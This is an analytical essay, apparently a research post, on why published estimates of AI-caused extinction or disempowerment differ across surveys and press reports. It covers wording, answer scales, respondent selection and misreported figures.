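The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* include a similar discussion. An employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the XPT team was surprised by the size of the effect and expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A commenter agreed but replied that the effect on the public was six orders of magnitude, so a much smaller effect on experts could still matter. If the new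 format lowered experts' estimates by a factor even a thousandth as large as the public's, a 3% risk would become about 0.005%.

Another commenter suspected that the examples had affected the answers more than the format had, and proposed testing the two separately. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, and another would answer in the 1-in-X format after seeing only fairly common events, such as rolling a five or dying in a car accident. In September 2024 Karger said his team hadn't yet tried the new format on experts or superforecasters, and no such test seems to have appeared since. AI Impacts could run one cheaply by giving a random group of ESPAI respondents a 1-in-X box with no examples.

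The institute plans to work on the wider problem. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among its research topics. Karger also described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that uses events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, to check which format gives more accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats do better than others, though Karger wasn't sure the finding would hold up.

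### How far to trust a very small number

Even a sincere and carefully considered estimate of 1 in 30 million would face an objection from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is

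P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Even 1 in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals got the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

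The standard is very hard for the XPT participants to meet. Someone who allows a 10% chance that their reasons for dismissing AI risk are wrong can only arrive at 1 in 30 million by putting the chance of extinction if those reasons are wrong below 1 in 3 million. People can justify numbers that low for lightning because there are long records of lightning deaths, but there is no such record for advanced AI.

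This doesn't make 5% correct. Ord and colleagues note that the correction hardly changes moderately high estimates, and might move 10% to 10.001%. The correction can also lower an estimate. If a researcher's argument for a 5% risk has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk is only 0.1% if it is, the overall figure drops to about 3.5%. The formula is a good reason to distrust an estimate of one in many millions, but it doesn't determine whether a researcher who types 5% should have typed 1% or 10%.

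## Can estimates from different surveys be compared?

ESPAI randomly assigned different question wordings to researchers from the same pool. Other surveys that reporters cite for "extinction risk" went to different people in different years, and several asked about something broader than extinction.

### Extinction or disempowerment?

ESPAI has this problem too, because its direct questions combine extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in one number. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of that number. Some respondents mentioned other risks in written comments, and she has the impression that AI researchers often worry more about other issues than extinction. She adds that the word "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than "disempowerment".

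Some people give very different probabilities for extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* summarizes the views of a computer science professor who works on alignment at a major AI lab. The professor gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent human disempowerment by then. If that disempowerment is severe enough to count in ESPAI's general question, the professor would have to answer at least 85%. A journalist who called that answer "extinction risk" would be reporting more than three times the professor's estimate for extinction.

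On separate questions in the XPT, AI experts gave a median estimate of 12% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and 3% for AI causing extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Both groups' estimates were at least four times as high for the less extreme disaster, so a headline figure for the risk of "catastrophe" depends heavily on which outcome it refers to.

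### Six surveys side by side

Four other surveys often come up alongside ESPAI and the XPT, or could easily be confused with them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of machine learning researchers conducted mostly in late 2019. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Greg Kestin and Nate Soares) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The organizers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers.

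| Respondents | Outcome | Condition or time limit | Answer scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (ESPAI, general question) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | Any percentage | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Human-level AI exists | Percentages for five outcomes | Median 2% |
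| XPT, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Any percentage | Median 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| NLP researchers, 2022 | Catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, caused by AI decisions | This century | Agree or disagree that it is "plausible" | 36% agreed |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Same as ESPAI | AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | Seven ranges | Mean 50.5% before the talk |
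| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Any percentage | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The 2019 survey is the closest match to ESPAI. It used the five outcomes of the overall-impact question, and its new respondents, like those of the 2022 ESPAI, had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Yet its median for "extremely bad" was 2%, while ESPAI's was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. One possible reason is that most respondents to the 2019 survey were asked about less capable machines, which they may have feared less. Their definition of human-level AI required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while ESPAI's required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

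Zhang and colleagues could partly check this, because they also sent the survey with the original definition to everyone who had answered in 2016. The two groups' overall views of the impact did not differ significantly, but only 84 people from 2016 responded, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Rounding may also have contributed. The 2% is a median, so it should not be compared with ESPAI's 2023 mean of 9%. The 2019 medians for the five outcomes add up to only 75%, which is possible for medians but not for means.

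The XPT experts' 3% is below the ESPAI median of 5%, as expected, since the XPT question covers a narrower outcome and has a time limit. But the XPT experts also spent months exchanging arguments with superforecasters, while ESPAI respondents spend about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire. Either difference, or rounding, could explain the two-point gap.

Experts and superforecasters in the XPT answered the same question, but their medians differ by a factor of eight, so wording can't explain the difference. The medians from ESPAI's different extinction wordings differ by at most a factor of two, so the choice of respondents can matter much more than wording.

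It is a coincidence that the NLP survey's 36% is close to the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Michael and colleagues asked whether it is "plausible" that AI decisions could cause such a catastrophe. That word has no fixed probability, so someone who puts the chance at 1% might agree while someone who puts it at 10% might not. The survey offered no neutral option and told people to choose "weakly agree" if they leaned even slightly that way. The 36% also leaves out those who called the question ill-posed, felt insufficiently informed or preferred not to say.

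The statement drew a lot of criticism from respondents. Some said they would have agreed with something less extreme than all-out nuclear war, and others objected that AI systems don't make decisions at all. Among women, 46% agreed, a higher share than among respondents overall. In the 2023 ESPAI, by contrast, women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Michael and colleagues suggest that women and minority groups may be drawing on AI's record of harming them disproportionately. If so, answers to the NLP question may have reflected a worry about present-day systems that answers to ESPAI's questions didn't, although the two surveys also covered different fields.

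### A mean of 50.5%

The Harvard result is the hardest to reconcile with ESPAI because the two surveys' main questions are worded identically. Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes futures where governments step in. That assumption should raise the estimates of people who expect regulation to reduce the risk.

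They also replaced the empty box with seven ranges, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%", and coded each answer as the middle of its range. Only two of the seven ranges lie below 20%, where most ESPAI answers fall. If the audience had picked ranges at random, the mean would have been 50%:

(2.5 + 12.5 + 30 + 50 + 70 + 87.5 + 97.5) / 7 = 50

The actual mean was 50.5%. This shows how far a scale like this can raise the average of a group with no firm views, though it doesn't show that people picked at random. Coding each range as its midpoint has a smaller effect by itself. Someone who believes 5% and picks "5–20%" is counted as 12.5%, and no answer can rise by more than 10 points this way. The coding could therefore raise ESPAI's mean from 16.2% to 26.2% at most, so something else must explain the rest of the gap.

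The obvious difference is the audience. Attendees had chosen to spend an evening discussing the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only 8 of the 89 who completed both surveys were faculty or academic researchers. Kestin and Soares list self-selection, the added assumption, the ranges and more than two years of AI progress as likely causes of the difference in estimates, but can't say how much each contributed. The same people's mean estimate rose to 56.9% after about an hour of talk and discussion.

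Another of their questions better shows how much the audience matters. Respondents were asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the exact words of a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. Before the talk, 93% agreed. In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters had agreed with the same sentence, as had about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The wording was the same each time, so it can't explain these differences, though changes in opinion between the surveys may explain some of them.

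### The safety leaders' 25%

The summit survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Unlike ESPAI's similar question, it doesn't mention AI, so nuclear war and engineered pandemics count too. It also leaves out "similarly" and "severe", so milder kinds of disempowerment could count. Respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One excluded any future still shaped by what humans would want on reflection. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% and attributed most of the risk to disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even today.

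All of this could raise the answers above ESPAI's, while the 2100 deadline should lower them. But the respondents were also very different from ESPAI's. Most of them work on these risks, and few would have chosen that career if they thought the risks were negligible. The lowest answer in the group was 5%, the same as the ESPAI median. One commenter on the results complained that the invitations favored people from one circle within AI safety, so the figures may not represent that field well either.

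ESPAI and the summit survey asked different people different questions, and the share of the 20-point gap due to wording can't be calculated from the two published medians. The summit's organizers could have measured the effect of wording with an experiment, by giving half of the attendees ESPAI's exact question. Any difference between the halves would have come from the wording.

### From a share of votes to a probability

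Even a carefully worded question can be misreported. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of several hundred experts. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panelists would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

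A forecast of how experts will vote on a scenario differs from the probability that the scenario will happen. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 23% for rapid progress even though they think it has no chance of happening. The two numbers would be equal if the panel were sure to vote unanimously for whichever scenario came true, but nobody expects that of several hundred experts. After a reader pointed out the problem in November 2025, the institute rewrote the result as a forecast of what panelists will say.

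### The public estimates of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote his post and replies from two colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and gave no number. Later that month, a DeepMind researcher, Neel Nanda, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Only his description of that chance as "ridiculously high" is a direct quotation.

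Hubinger's and Nanda's figures are almost identical, but Hubinger's covers only ten years and Nanda's, as reported, has no time limit. If a 10% risk per decade lasted for a century, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Hubinger may not expect the risk to stay constant, but his estimate is compatible with a long-run risk much higher than 10%.

The headlines dropped different parts of Hubinger's sentence. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* leaves out the ten-year period. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, keeps the ten years but changes "more than 10%" to 10% and adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the words VandeHei and Allen quote. With that condition, the number is no longer his estimate of the overall risk, because the world might adopt the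 safeguards.

Some reports also mix extinction with other disasters. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, covers a remark in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control but did not explicitly mention extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) moves from researchers calculating the risk of extinction to odds of 10% or 20% for "AI catastrophe". Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Scribner lists an estimate of 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called such numbers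 a wild guess.

In a chart in the same article, experts give a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic harm seems to include outcomes short of extinction, since the chart also gives 12.8% for false information, which is hard to imagine as a forecast of extinction. Under that headline, though, a reader could easily take the 21.5% for the chance of everyone dying by 2030.

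Hubinger's figure can be compared with ESPAI's results in one direction. Everyone dying within ten years would count as extinction or disempowerment at any time, so if his views are coherent, he would also answer above 10% to the general question. That answer wouldn't be unusual, since 47% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 gave at least 10%. But an ESPAI answer can't be read as an estimate of the chance that everyone dies within ten years, because a respondent who typed 10% may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment in the 22nd century. A few volunteered estimates also don't show what researchers at the AI companies typically believe, since people with low estimates have less reason to announce them.

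### Does asking about extinction promote the idea?

Thomas Dietterich objected to ESPAI on the grounds that asking about extinction promotes the idea, and this objection would apply to nearly all of these surveys. He also told Scientific American that not every researcher accepts that HLMI will be built, and that almost any answer to a question that assumes it will be could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. He complained that it invites speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism.

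ESPAI's own results count against parts of this criticism. Only the overall-impact question tells people to assume HLMI, and it produced the lowest mean of the four questions. The loss-of-control question comes closest to naming a mechanism, and it produced the highest mean, so naming a mechanism doesn't seem to make people give lower estimates.

Dietterich's main point is harder to answer. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't show that asking leaves the answers unchanged. The AI Impacts FAQ adds that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. This addresses a different worry, that people who disapprove of the topic quit and leave the more fearful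 respondents behind. It answers that worry fairly well, especially since 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

Starting with misinformation for half the respondents doesn't answer Dietterich's objection. The other half saw extinction mentioned first, and all four questions contain the words "human extinction". If reading the question makes extinction seem like a serious possibility, starting with misinformation won't undo that. A better test would ask a random group, without mentioning extinction, to describe the worst outcome they think AI could realistically cause and estimate its likelihood. If hardly anyone in that group brought up extinction or a loss of human control, Dietterich's case would be much stronger.
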